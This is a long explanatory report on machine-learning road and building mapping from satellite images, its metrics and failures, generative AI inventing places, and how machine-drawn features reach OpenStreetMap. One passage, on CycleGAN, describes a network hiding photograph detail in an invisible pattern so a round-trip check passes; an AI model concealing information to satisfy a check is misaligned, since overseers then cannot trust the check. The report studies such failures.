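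For drivers, a false bridge on the map is much worse than a missing one. If the map omits a real bridge, the driver takes a long detour but arrives, whereas a driver sent to a false bridge reaches the riverbank and then has to drive the 30 km detour anyway. An agency that sends out ambulances would want to know which kind of mistake lowered the score, and it cannot learn this from APLS alone.

APLS also gives more weight to links that more routes depend on. If only one route in 100 uses the bridge, the score stays above 0.99, even though that route may be the only way into a village. *Road Network Reconstruction from Satellite Images with Machine Learning* (2019) warns that the score can mislead on small networks, which have few routes to average.

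Wei and colleagues suggest that APLS may also reward continuity even when some of the links are wrong. In an experiment, they removed the image evidence from the step that decides which points to join, leaving the model to work from the arrangement of the points. Precision fell from 91% to 81%, but APLS rose slightly, from 68.9 to 69.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. The likely reason is that a guessed link often reconnects a broken route, and the gain can outweigh the damage from false links elsewhere. Anyone choosing a road model by APLS should therefore look at its precision as well.

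### Predicting the graph directly

Gaps in a road mask become gaps in the network, so many researchers now train models to produce the graph directly. *DeH4R* (2025) distinguishes methods that grow a graph from methods that generate the whole graph at once. RoadTracer, an early graph-growing method, starts at one point and follows the road step by step. This is slow, and an early wrong turn can make the rest of the graph wrong. Graph-generating methods such as SAM-Road mark likely road points across the whole image and then predict which pairs to connect.

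LineGraph2Road extends this approach by comparing each possible link with the links next to it before accepting or rejecting it, which helps the model trace a road where trees hide it. It also has a separate detector for overpasses, trained to find the ends of road segments that cross without meeting. *VisAdj* (2026) replaces only the part of SAM-Road++ that decides which points are connected.

The table gives APLS on a scale of 0 to 100 for three sets of test images. City-Scale covers 20 US cities. SpaceNet covers Las Vegas, Paris, Shanghai and Khartoum. Global-Scale, which Yin and colleagues assembled, includes rural and mountain roads from every continent except Antarctica.

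| Method | Year | City-Scale | SpaceNet | Global-Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sat2Graph | 2020 | 63.1 | 64.4 | 26.8 |
| SAM-Road | 2024 | 68.4 | 71.6 | 59.1 |
| SAM-Road++ | 2024 | 68.3 | 73.4 | 62.2 |
| MaGRoad | 2025 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 60.2 |
| LineGraph2Road, with overpass detector | 2026 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| SAM-Road++ with VisAdj | 2026 | 69.4 | 75.4 | – |

Scores in the well-studied cities have risen only a few points since 2024. The largest recent improvement is on Global-Scale, where LineGraph2Road beat the earlier methods by more than six points. Even there, it found only 51% of the road network, though 90% of what it drew was real.

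Overpasses remain the clearest failure. In the City-Scale test, LineGraph2Road correctly reconstructed 740 of 2,030 crossings between roads on different levels (36%), compared with 15% for SAM-Road. About a fifth of the overpasses that LineGraph2Road drew had no match in the reference data. Adding LineGraph2Road's detector to SAM-Road increased the number of overpasses it found but lowered its APLS from 68.4 to 66.8, apparently because the extra points created more possible wrong connections.

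A faster version of MaGRoad shows why F1 cannot replace a route score such as APLS. On unpaved roads, its F1 rose from 78.9 to 82.2 while its APLS fell from 72.6 to 69.3. The faster version places more points along the roads, which recovers more of them but also adds small errors in how they join.

All these models do much worse in places unlike those in their training images. Yin and colleagues set aside 130 images of Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Lucerne and used no images of those cities for training. SAM-Road++ had an APLS of 43.2 on this set, compared with 62.2 on images from regions it had trained on. An agency planning to use such a model in a new country should expect a score closer to the lower figure until it has tested the model there.

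Another line of work uses vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that take both images and text. *PAVE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that these models lose track of the geometry when matching one lane across a satellite image, street-level photographs and a road network. Its system takes measurements with ordinary code, uses the model only for judgements that code cannot make, and then checks those judgements with more code. *PAVE* also applied this approach to editing a real network according to a planning brief, and 16 of the 18 edits passed every network check. None passed when the model wrote its own editing code.

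### Meta's road detector

Meta, then called Facebook, built one of the most widely used machine-made road datasets. Its detector is a segmentation model, so its output is subject to the weaknesses of converting masks to graphs. Facebook AI's *Mapping roads through deep learning and weakly supervised training* (2019) describes the model as a modified D-LinkNet, a design that had won a road extraction competition the year before.

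The main problem was training data. Facebook first trained the model on its own corrected road map of Thailand. Accuracy was high there but dropped sharply in other countries. The company then turned to weakly supervised training, in which a model learns from very many imperfect labels instead of a few careful ones. The labels came from OpenStreetMap. Software drew every mapped road as a strip five pixels (about 3 metres) wide, whatever its true width. Some strips lay beside the road because volunteers had traced it from a different satellite image.

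By accepting these errors, Facebook obtained about 1.8 million training images covering some 1.8 million square kilometres on six continents. The competition dataset, DeepGlobe, covered about 1,600 square kilometres in India, Indonesia and Thailand. On test images from other places, the model trained on OpenStreetMap reached a mean IoU of 0.355, against 0.218 for the one trained on DeepGlobe. In Kampala, the DeepGlobe model had drawn many roads through houses, while the OpenStreetMap model performed well. Still, an IoU of 0.355 is low, and because IoU compares pixels, it doesn't measure how many of the roads connect.

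Facebook AI acknowledges that its model sometimes maps dry riverbeds, narrow beaches and canals as roads, and that it can miss roads and connection points. A dry riverbed looks much like a dirt road because it is a pale, winding strip with vegetation on both sides. The choice of training images may have made such confusion more common. Facebook discarded every image with fewer than 25 mapped roads, because volunteers had often mapped only the major roads in such places. This kept many unlabelled roads out of the training data, but it also removed much of the world's most sparsely populated land, where training a model to tell tracks from streams matters most. Sloan, Talkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Remote Roads Using Artificial Intelligence and Satellite Imagery*, looked briefly at Facebook's roads in remote parts of Brazil, India and Panama. They found various rivers and dry riverbeds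 mapped as roads, but did not measure how common the error was.

OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Facebook AI-Assisted Road Tracing* lists similar faults that editors of the data encounter. Facebook's detector marks streams as roads, and where the image is confusing, it joins some roads that should be separate and fails to join others that should connect. The wiki advises editors to check such places against different imagery or GPS tracks, and adds that these places confuse human mappers too. The roads can also be out of date, because Facebook reran its detector only occasionally while the satellite images kept changing.

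According to the wiki, the system infers each road's type from neighbouring roads, so a farm track that branches off a larger road may get the larger road's type. Volunteers raised the same problem in 2019, when Facebook announced RapiD, an editor that offers the machine-drawn roads as suggestions. Several noticed that the suggestions were mostly "residential", and one pointed out that many rural roads belong in a different class. An engineer on the project replied that the right type often depends on local context, which can vary by country. Early users also reported short false spurs, junctions that did not quite meet and roads drawn over buildings. The engineer said the team was already working on the spurs and junctions.

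### Roads outside cities

Most test images show cities, but the places that most need new road maps are often rural. Models trained in cities transfer badly to the countryside because, according to *DSFC-Net* (2026), rural roads are much narrower, their surfaces vary more and vegetation hides more of them. Unpaved roads are harder to extract even in cities. Van Etten's pipeline scored 0.81 on APLS in Las Vegas, where the streets are wide and paved, but 0.64 in Khartoum, where many roads are narrow strips of dirt the same colour as the ground beside them.

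The labels are less reliable too. Wei and colleagues found that the reference data for Global-Scale often labels unpaved tracks as roads in one region but leaves similar tracks unlabelled in another. A model trained on both regions learns from inconsistent labels, and the test counts some real tracks it detects as false positives.

Guan and colleagues built a dataset for these conditions, WildRoad, which covers 2,100 square kilometres of forest, farmland, desert and mountain on six continents. MaGRoad scored 72.6 on it, about the same as in US cities, which suggests that suitable training images can make up for much of the difficulty. The score may be somewhat too high, because annotators corrected drafts drawn by earlier versions of the model, so a faint track that both the model and the annotator missed would not count as an omission.

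Sloan and colleagues tested three simpler segmentation models in remote, often forested parts of Indonesia, Malaysia and Papua New Guinea. They traced the visible roads by hand on 200 satellite images with pixels about 5 metres wide, so many tracks were narrower than a pixel. The F1 scores ranged from 72% to 81%, and the mean IoU from 43% to 58%. An earlier study in the Brazilian Amazon used a similar model on coarser images and had an F1 of 65% to 68%. Sloan and colleagues cut their images into small tiles and rotated some to make extra examples before dividing the tiles at random between training and testing. A test tile could therefore be a rotated copy of a training tile, so the scores are probably a little too high.

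They thought the most likely serious error was missing faint, half-overgrown tracks. The models also sometimes mapped the artificial edges of the images as roads. The two models with the best scores did well partly because they detected faint roads, though only as thin or broken lines. The third model drew fewer roads but with more solid lines. None of these scores measures whether the roads connect.

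Broken lines are still useful for monitoring forests, which was the study's purpose. Road surveys in remote regions regularly find 2 to 13 times the length of road recorded in government sources or online databases, and a few fragments are enough to show that loggers or miners have reached a valley. But a medical team driving into the same valley needs a map that shows a continuous road. Software would have to fill many gaps to produce one from these fragments, and in a forest full of streams, some of the new links would cross water where there is no bridge.

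## Generative AI that invents places and detail

Software that fills gaps in a road network can fabricate links only between roads that a model has already detected. A generative model doesn't have this limit, because it learns from examples what a certain kind of picture or text usually contains, then produces a new one that fits the pattern. Maps of rural Idaho usually include town names, so a model asked for such a map will write town names even if it has no information about which towns are there.

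A detection model leaves an area blank if nothing there scores highly enough, and its false buildings are usually real objects it has misidentified, such as rocks. A generative model has to fill the whole image, so it adds typical features where its input doesn't show what is there. Its output is often an image without a confidence score for each object, so users can't filter out invented objects by setting a minimum score.

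### The Idaho forecast map

In January 2026 the US National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332* dates the post to Saturday 3 January. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed weaker gusts to the south, in "Whata Bod". These towns and several other places on the map do not exist, and the map also had spelling and geographical errors. According to Mellen, the office deleted the post on Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it. Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns* noted that the replacement had fewer errors but still looked AI-generated.

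The agency said a local office had used AI to create the base map, the towns and terrain shown beneath the forecast. The wind forecast itself may have been sound.

Comparing the labels with an official list of place names would have caught both towns, but apparently nobody did so. That check would still have missed a real town drawn in the wrong place. Positions are harder to check because a generated map is an image whose labels have no coordinates, so software would have to read each name and work out which point on the ground it refers to. The office could have avoided these problems by drawing the forecast over an ordinary map database, where each label comes from a record with a known position.

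The agency's rules didn't require any of this. It told the Post that staff do not commonly use AI for public content, but that it does not prohibit them from doing so. John Sokich, who worked there for 45 years, said its policy is to label experimental products and thought the missing label was an oversight. A label would have warned readers but left the false towns on the map. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, doubted that forecasters would use generative AI when public safety was at stake. He may be right, but that depends on the judgement of whoever is on duty. In November 2025, the Rapid City office in South Dakota had already posted a forecast with misspelled place names and Google Gemini's logo, although the agency did not confirm that AI had made it.

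The Idaho map is nearly a year old, and image generators have improved since, so it is poor evidence of how often current models garble names. But better spelling would make fabricated towns harder to notice. "Whata Bod" looks absurd, but a reader from outside the area would have no reason to doubt a town called Cedar Flat. Models also still have trouble with map geometry, as the *PAVE* tests on road networks showed.

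### Sharpening satellite images

Super-resolution software turns a coarse image into a finer one. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most places every five to ten days and the images are free, but each pixel covers 10 metres of ground. Sharper images are expensive or infrequent, which makes super-resolution attractive. The Allen Institute for AI has used it to produce Satlas, a worldwide map of sharpened Sentinel-2 images from 2023.

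A coarse satellite image doesn't contain the detail that software adds when it sharpens the image. Suppose the software divides each 10-metre pixel into 16 pixels of 2.5 metres, and the ground in one pixel is a dark field with a bright hut, 5 metres square. The hut fills four of the small pixels. The satellite recorded only the average brightness, which is the same for all nine positions where the hut could fit on the finer grid. A patch of pale soil could also produce that average. Without clues from neighbouring pixels, a model that draws a hut has at best a one-in-nine chance of putting it in the right place.

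*InfScene-SR*, a 2026 paper on sharpening large scenes, explains why the result can nevertheless look sharp. A network trained to minimise the error in each pixel produces the average of all the plausible images, which is blurred. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, produces one plausible image instead. In the example, the diffusion model draws a crisp hut, while the average is a pale smudge that lets anyone see the position is uncertain.

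Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, show mathematically that some of these errors come from the problem itself, so a better model cannot remove them. They write the coarse image as

y = f(x) + e

where x is the real scene, f reduces its resolution and e is noise. If two realistic scenes, x₁ and x₂, could both have produced y, then any single sharpened image φ(y) must satisfy

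max(‖φ(y) − x₁‖, ‖φ(y) − x₂‖) ≥ ½ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The double bars denote how much two images differ. A model can minimize the larger error by drawing an image halfway between the two scenes, but an image halfway between an intact house and a ruin is not useful.

To look for such cases, Iagaru and colleagues edited sharp satellite images, keeping only the part of each edit that almost vanishes at Sentinel-2's resolution. In one image they replaced buildings in good condition with ones in poor condition. The edited scene looked realistic and the coarse version barely changed, so no model could tell the buildings' condition from the coarse image alone. When they tried to remove a group of houses this way, the houses only blurred, because removing them completely would have noticeably changed the coarse pixels.

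A sharpened image may therefore be good evidence that a village exists but useless for judging whether its houses are still standing. The Allen Institute says high-resolution images can help estimate damage after disasters. Two hand-picked examples are reason enough not to grade damage from sharpened Sentinel-2 images without other evidence, though they can't show how often intact and damaged buildings look alike at 10 metres.

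For *Zooming Out on Zooming In* (Wolters, Bastani and Kembhavi, 2023), an annotator counted fabricated buildings by comparing sharpened versions of 256 US scenes with real aerial photographs. ESRGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It reproduced 94.7% of the real buildings but added 0.41 false ones per image, or about 105 in all. SR3, a diffusion model, reproduced only 81.8% and added 0.43 false ones per image. SR3 also drew roads that did not exist and, in one scene, replaced a river with a grassy field.

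Satlas uses an adapted ESRGAN and combines 6 to 18 images of each place, which gives it more evidence than a single image. But all of its sharp training images came from the United States, so in Kenya or the Philippines the model may well add detail typical of American suburbs. The error rate on US scenes doesn't show how often that happens. The Allen Institute, which developed Satlas, warns that some outputs are incorrect.

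### Does sharpening help a detection model?

An agency might hope to sharpen free satellite images and then run a building detector on them. Li, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Visual Fidelity*. They used nine super-resolution models to convert Sentinel-2 images to the 0.6-metre resolution of US aerial photographs, which meant turning each original pixel into about 280. They then trained three detection networks on the original, sharpened and real aerial images. The table gives results for the Swin Transformer, which did best on the originals. Its F1 scores are calculated per pixel, so they are not comparable with the scores for whole buildings in the earlier sections.

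| Images | Buildings, F1 | Roads, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Sentinel-2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Sharpened with SeD, the best of the nine | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Sharpened with ESRGAN | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Real aerial photographs | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Seven of the nine sharpening models made the detector worse at finding buildings. Li and colleagues had retrained the detector on each model's output, so unfamiliar images do not explain the drop. They suspect that the sharpened images contained false patterns that did not match the labels. Weaker detectors gained more from sharpening. The best sharpening raised U-Net's building score from 0.31 to 0.46, probably because it made evidence already in the coarse image easier for U-Net to use.

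Satlas enlarges its images by a smaller factor, so they may contain fewer errors than these. But Wolters and colleagues found no overall benefit from sharpened images at that scale. A detector scored 0.89 on wind turbines with the original images and 0.71 with images sharpened by ESRGAN.

Li and colleagues also found that standard image-quality scores did not reliably predict which of the leading models would help a detector most, so a buyer comparing super-resolution products should ask for a test on the actual mapping task.

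### Checking a sharpened image

The simplest automatic check shrinks the sharpened image back to its original resolution and compares it with the original image. OpenSR-test, a benchmark that *DiffFuSR* (2025) uses to evaluate its model, includes this as a test of "consistency". The check would catch a fabricated warehouse, which would change the brightness of many coarse pixels, but it would accept the hut in any of its nine positions.

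Finding the misplaced hut requires a real high-resolution image of the same place. OpenSR-test uses such an image to measure false details, missing details and correct additions separately. All three measures are necessary because a model can avoid false details by adding nothing, and *Hallucination Score* (2025) notes that a blurry image may contain no hallucinations. *VHA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to write questions and answers about each image and test them on the other. If the sharpened image shows a building beside a river and the real one does not, the answers will differ. These methods help developers compare models, but an agency that has the real image does not need the sharpened one.

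*Hallucination Score* treats a difference from the real image as a hallucination only to the extent that it looks out of place. This definition may suit holiday photographs, but it would hardly count a believable house invented in an empty field, which is among the most dangerous errors on a map.

Planet, a satellite company, supplies a warning with each sharpened image. Its SuperRes product converts 3-metre pixels to 2-metre ones, a much smaller step than those above. Davis, Perin and colleagues, in *Planet SuperRes*, describe how the model also learned to predict its own error for each pixel. Planet converts this prediction into a confidence score:

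confidence = 100 × (1 − min(E / 2500, 1))

Here E is the predicted error in the pixel's brightness values. In a crowded car park, where the coarse image could not show individual cars, the model drew cars whose shapes and directions could be wrong. The confidence layer correctly gave the area a low score.

The layer's score concerns brightness, not whether an object exists, so Planet overstates what it can do by promoting it as a way to tell "observed facts" from "educated inferences". Davis and colleagues acknowledge that small bright objects tend to score low partly because the training images did not line up perfectly, so a real hut with a shiny tin roof could be flagged. The layer might also fail to flag a fabricated hut the same colour as the soil.

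Users can also run a diffusion model several times from different random noise and compare the results. If a hut moves between runs, the model is clearly guessing where it is. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the hut is real, because a model can repeat the same false detail every time. Iagaru and colleagues warn that such uncertainty estimates can make hallucinations look like high-confidence features.

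### Translating between photographs and maps

Image-to-image networks can turn an aerial photograph directly into a picture of a map. *HPix* (2024) combines one network for the overall layout with another for local detail, then uses the generated map to mark road junctions and group buildings by size. Any fabricated road can therefore produce a false junction.

One popular design, CycleGAN, seems to contain its own check. Network F turns a photograph x into a map, and network G turns the map back into a photograph. Training encourages

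G(F(x)) ≈ x

so a successful round trip might suggest that the map is faithful. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) found otherwise. F had hidden details of the photograph in a faint pattern, in parts of the map that looked blank, and G used the pattern to restore them. The photograph came back almost intact even though the visible map had left those details out. The experiment is old, but the weakness applies to any pair of networks trained together in this way. A good round trip shows that the networks can exchange information, and somebody still has to compare the visible map with the ground.

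Other systems generate satellite images from maps. *Beyond Edge Maps* (2026) tested three ways of doing this with OpenStreetMap data, and all three added buildings where the real images had none. *OSMGen* (2025) generates matching before-and-after images and proposes them as training data for segmentation and change detection. If a generated image shows a house that the map lacks, a detection model trained on the image and the map would learn to treat the house as background, and could later miss real houses.

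### Invented destinations

Language models can invent places in text as well as on maps. Descriptions of hikes usually include a trail name, a distance and a viewpoint, so a model asked to suggest a quiet walk may supply all three for a trail that does not exist. This advice reaches the traveller without going through the checks applied to a map database. Travellers could catch most such inventions by looking for the trail on an established map or asking the local park office.

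Generative AI can also get details wrong about real places, so confirming that a place exists is not enough. The AI Incident Database lists a September 2025 case in which ChatGPT reportedly gave the wrong hours for the ropeway on Mount Misen in Japan, leaving a couple stranded after a hike. The mountain and ropeway both exist, so only checking the timetable would have helped.

Conventional software can make the same kind of mistake. *You Probably Shouldn't Use Google Maps for Hiking* (Crowe, 2026) discusses hikers in British Columbia who needed rescue after Google Maps estimated their route at 5 hours 13 minutes. The route can take 8 to 14 hours, and many people spread it over two or three days. Google's estimate was based on city walking speed.

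### Satellite images made to deceive

People can also use image generators to fake satellite pictures deliberately. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) criticised a new Google feature for making this easier. A few months earlier, a widely shared post claimed that somebody had painted silhouettes of planes on the ground as decoys for military strikes. Soar Atlas' *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026) reports that the post's picture was AI-generated, and advises readers to be suspicious of images that name no source or show more detail than commercial satellites usually capture. These signs catch careless fakes, but a forger can avoid them by adding a supplier's name and blurring the picture.

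Comparing images from different suppliers is a stronger check because it does not depend on the forger's mistakes. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of forest. Other suppliers' images showed buildings and paved ground there. The editing was crude, but the same comparison would also have exposed a flawless AI-generated forest.

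The images have to come from separate sources and from about the same date, since a real building can go up or burn down between two photographs. Such images are hardest to get just after a disaster, when the only recent image of a town may come from a single satellite pass.

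## How machine-drawn features enter shared maps

A false road in a model's output can mislead people only once someone adds it to a map that others use. OpenStreetMap doesn't require approval for new features, so a road goes live as soon as a mapper uploads it, and other volunteers can check it only afterwards. Keeping false roads off the live map therefore depends largely on who checks them before the upload.

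### Three routes to the user

In a bulk import, a mapper converts an outside dataset to OpenStreetMap's format and uploads it in large batches. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Import/Guidelines* give local mappers a chance to inspect the converted file before upload, but nobody has to check every feature. Some importers want software to do most of the checking. In *Revolutionizing building import in Poland with AI*, NorthCrab wrote in 2023 about using AI to screen buildings, with the goal of tools that need "little to no human intervention". Niroshan and Carswell (2026), in *Addressing GeoAI Governance*, tested a prototype in Dublin that would admit 93.6% of machine-drawn buildings without a person seeing them.

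In the second route, mappers review features one at a time inside an editor. Rapid, a web editor that Meta developed, displays machine-drawn roads and buildings over a satellite image, and the mapper accepts, corrects or ignores each one. The software compares its roads with OpenStreetMap and offers only the missing ones, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki. The MapWithAI plugin brings the same data into JOSM, a desktop editor for experienced mappers. HOT's fAIr also belongs to this route.

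On this route, a person sees every feature before it goes live but may barely check it. In the forum thread *Rapid's Data Integration Capabilities*, one mapper wrote that some people accept suggestions "extremely quickly without thinking", and agreed with another that such editing hardly differs from an import. In *Primjena umjetne inteligencije u generiranju zgrada u OpenStreetMapu*, a short Croatian review of research on AI-generated buildings, Frančula (2025) reports that after the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria, many novices accepted AI-generated data without checking it, and volunteers had to map the places again.

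The third route bypasses OpenStreetMap. From 2020 to 2024 Meta published Daylight, a copy of OpenStreetMap that came with separate files of Microsoft's buildings and Meta's own machine-drawn roads. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Meta (company)* describes how Meta screened the OpenStreetMap edits for vandalism. Such screening does not establish whether a machine-drawn building exists. Meta has since moved this work to Overture, which merges machine-drawn buildings directly into its building layer. No volunteer accepts them one by one. Spending one second on each of Google's 1.8 billion detections would take one person 57 years without a break. Errors on this route stay out of OpenStreetMap, but a resident who notices a false house in an app built on Overture may find nothing in OpenStreetMap to delete.

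### Facebook's uploads in Egypt

In 2016 Facebook ran its road detector on satellite images of Egypt and uploaded the results to OpenStreetMap in changesets, which are groups of edits submitted together. Each changeset held about 10,000 ways, OpenStreetMap's term for lines and outlines. In the discussion attached to one of them, *Changeset* 41096427, a volunteer asked where this "huge" amount of data came from, whether its licence allowed the upload and whether a company was behind it.

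A user of the CrowdAtlas account replied that the roads came from machine learning. The user said the team had "a manual curation process" but had faced new challenges as it moved into Egypt's major cities. They offered to list the uploads for removal and proposed focusing on major roads from then on. The user did not give a name, Yin, or mention working on Facebook's road detection until another volunteer asked directly about the company.

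The same volunteer pointed out that Facebook's roads in Thailand had also caused significant problems. Yin answered that all of them had already been reverted, and promised to add no new roads anywhere "until we get the process right". According to the wiki's page on Meta, the Egyptian roads were also reverted, but its only source for this is a 2018 comment on the discussion site Hacker News.

Facebook had people check the roads before they went live, but the check failed. Yin didn't say how long these curators spent on each road or what they looked for. They may have hurried, or they may have been unable to tell a road from something else in the image, and each problem would need a different remedy. Part of the anger was about secrecy, which was easier to fix. One volunteer wrote that a tag naming the tool and the imagery would have avoided much of the upset.

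### Mapper, reviewer and final pass

Facebook started again in Thailand in June 2017 and in Indonesia in March 2018, using a much more elaborate process, described on the OpenStreetMap Wiki. Before starting on a country, the team asked local mappers how they classified roads. It then divided the area into squares. For each square, a mapper added the software's useful suggestions, corrected shapes and road types, and dealt with the editor's automatic warnings before uploading. Mappers handled bridges and railway crossings entirely themselves, because the software could not identify them.

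A reviewer then opened the square in JOSM, where the machine-drawn roads appeared in a distinct style. The reviewer fixed small mistakes and sent larger ones back. Once the project was complete, the team checked the whole area again, because a road's type is often easier to judge from the network around it.

On the wiki's account, the mapper uploaded the roads before the reviewer saw them. Only one person had looked at a road when it went live, and the later rounds corrected mistakes that drivers could already have met. Thailand gained 515,306 km of roads by December 2018, and Indonesia 614,328 km by September 2019. (Both totals include roads that other people added in the same period.)

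In 2019 Facebook released its map editor to the public as RapiD, now called Rapid. The public version included the suggestions and automatic warnings, but only Facebook's own team had the reviewer and the final pass, so a volunteer who uses Rapid alone completes only the first of the three rounds.

### The complaints from Thailand

Many Thai mappers disliked the results of the new process as well. In the forum thread *Facebookstreetmap.com*, a long-standing contributor called Tom complained in 2018 that Facebook's team had tagged ordinary roads between villages as farm tracks. Tom also doubted that anyone could work carefully at the team's pace. One Facebook account claimed 33,800 roads in two months, which Tom put at 600 a day. In an eight-hour day, that allows 48 seconds per road.

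Others had the opposite complaint. Peter, who had just retired to the central plains, found farm tracks and driveways tagged as residential streets, and expected to end up stranded in the rice paddies if he relied on the map. Russ had ridden along some of them. The Map Room blog's *Complaints about Facebook's Automated Edits in Thailand* later quoted a mapper named Russ McD, who said that irrigation ditches and even an airport runway had been mapped as residential roads. He is apparently the same Russ, so the blog is not independent confirmation.

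The ditches and the runway are misread features. Most of the other complaints concern real roads labelled as the wrong type, and a satellite image often doesn't show which type is right. Jeff, who worked on quality assurance at Facebook, gave an example in the thread. The team first classed unpaved roads between villages as ordinary minor roads. Then somebody visited one and found it much worse than it looked in the image. After that, the team chose the lower class in doubtful cases, "to avoid routing mistakes".

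This is a sensible policy for drivers, since a detour is better than getting stuck. It explains Tom's complaint, but not Peter's driveways. Jeff also said that some mappers found the team's lines too detailed and others found them not detailed enough. He asked for the identifiers of specific roads. In Russ's experience, the answers to specific questions were never specific.

Dave, another regular in the thread, didn't want Facebook to leave. He found lines that stopped short and roads that the model had missed under trees, but preferred having the data because changing a road's type takes less effort than drawing the road. He also admitted that Thai mappers had never agreed on what a track was. Nobody counted the errors, so the error rate is unknown.

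### The community's rules

An importer must first check that the data's licence is compatible with OpenStreetMap's. The importer then publishes a plan for merging the data with the existing map and checking its quality, gets local mappers' agreement, posts the proposal for review and waits 14 days. The uploads come from a separate account, which makes them easier to find and remove. Under the guidelines, the importer should also explain what will happen to buildings that mappers have already deleted, perhaps after a visit, because a careless import would put them back.

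Local mappers can catch errors at this stage that a distant reviewer would probably miss, because they know what local features look like from above. When somebody proposed importing Google's Open Buildings, a reply in *What about importing Open Building?* pointed out that the licence was incompatible at the time. Another reply reported that mappers in countries such as Zambia and Ghana had found boats, fishing platforms and termite mounds labelled as buildings.

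The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Automated Edits code of conduct* covers any change that the person in control doesn't review object by object. It requires documentation, discussion, a small first run and a tag that marks the edits as mechanical. Snow, of the Data Working Group, which enforces these rules, told one mapper that edits that break them usually get reverted even when the data is fine.

A suggestion accepted in Rapid falls outside this code as long as the mapper really reviews it. Hormann (2018) offered a practical test in *Learning to Use Machine Learning*. If another mapper questions a feature and the honest answer would begin "I don't know", the mapper who added it has made an import or a mechanical edit and should have followed the rules. This test is useful, but only the mapper who added the feature can apply it, because an uploaded road looks the same whether the mapper considered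 it for two seconds or two minutes.

Companies and campaigns that direct a group of editors must also follow the Organised Editing Guidelines. In February 2026 the Data Working Group blocked aiMotive, a developer of automated-driving software, for not following them. Snijder lifted the block on the group's behalf after aiMotive documented its editing on the wiki, promised to name its sources better and agreed to inform mappers in the United States.

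OpenStreetMap's main new policy on AI concerns forum discussion. *Proposed change to moderation policy regarding AI* reports that moderators approved a proposal on 3 June 2025 aimed at chatbot text that people paste into the forum with little effort. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Board/Minutes/2025-06* (2025) lists changes to the moderation policy on the agenda for 26 June. For map data, the Data Working Group has applied older rules to new cases. In 2025 Fitzpatrick blocked an account called DeepScanBot until its owner followed the import and organised-editing procedures and named a source. A year later, in *OSM_PGM_TR blocked by Fizzie-DWG*, Fitzpatrick told another importer, who had written a plan and a forum post, apparently with a chatbot, that "walls of AI text" did not count as communicating with other mappers.

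In OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Foundation/AGM2025/Election to Board/Answers and manifestos/Q05 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Roland Olbricht, a board member standing for re-election, wrote that much of OpenStreetMap's quality control works by tracing data to the person who mapped it. If someone has confused tracks with streets in one village, others can check the rest of that person's edits. Olbricht argued that nobody has a comparable understanding of how AI tools fail, and that "compelling-and-wrong data" is more dangerous than obvious mistakes.

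### Finding AI buildings after the upload

Fila, Štampach and Herfort (2025), in *AI-generated buildings in OpenStreetMap*, used source tags such as "microsoft/BuildingFootprints" to find machine-drawn buildings already in OpenStreetMap. According to Frančula's summary of the study, about 20.3 million buildings, or 3.45% of the total, had this tag on 1 January 2024. More than half of all the AI buildings were in the United States, and the United States, Nigeria, Algeria, India and Kenya together had 75%.

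In most countries, mappers had changed AI-generated buildings in OpenStreetMap less often than other buildings. Either the AI-generated buildings needed less correction or nobody had checked them. HeiGIT's *New Paper "AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap"* compares the pattern to humanitarian mapping, where volunteers draw many buildings during a crisis and seldom update them. This comparison favours the second explanation.

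The one area that Fila and colleagues examined closely, in Nigeria, doesn't fit this pattern. Mappers there had modified 82% of Microsoft's buildings after upload. Frančula takes this as evidence that contributors actively check AI data. That may be true in this area, but Fila and colleagues chose it because reference data was available, and a place with good reference data has probably had more attention than most.

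In the same area, Microsoft's data was generally reliable for the buildings it showed, but it missed a significant number of others. A mapper who only accepts suggestions will leave those out. The finished map may look more complete than it is, because if it shows 60 of a village's 90 houses, a reader has little reason to suspect that the rest are missing.

Counts based on source tags probably miss some AI buildings. In the forum thread *How to keep track of AI building outlines corrected (tag?)*, one mapper explained that about half of the AI buildings they added needed only a small shift, and they kept the source tag on those. They removed the tag when an outline needed major changes, reasoning that the building was no longer really Microsoft's. If many mappers do this, the statistics leave out the buildings that needed the most correction and make the model look better than it was.

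### Recognising machine-drawn roads

Fila and colleagues could not do the same for roads, because tags don't reliably identify the machine-drawn ones. Facebook tagged its roads in Thailand and Indonesia "import=yes", but later used only "source=maxar", after the company that supplied the satellite images. Someone tracing a road by hand from the same images could use the same tag. Facebook's own teams also labelled their changesets "#mapwithai", but other people who use its roads often leave that label out.

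In *Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping*, Andorful, Herfort and colleagues (2025) analysed what contributors say about AI-assisted roads. Contributors complained about inadequate tagging, the loss of local context and the influence of companies. The researchers then tested whether machine-learning models could recognise such roads without a tag.

The spacing of points along a road may help show whether a machine drew it. *Discerning Undeclared AI-Generated Data in OpenStreetMap* found that the density of points was uniform in Microsoft's machine-drawn roads and varied much more in volunteers' roads. According to the review *Roads Generated by Artificial Intelligence in OpenStreetMap* (2026), Andorful and colleagues worked with roads from Malaysia and Tanzania. Their models did best on benchmark data that no person had edited and worse on real AI-assisted edits. Information about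 timing improved the results, but the researchers warn that these patterns change quickly. A detector trained on one company's roads may fail when the company updates its software.

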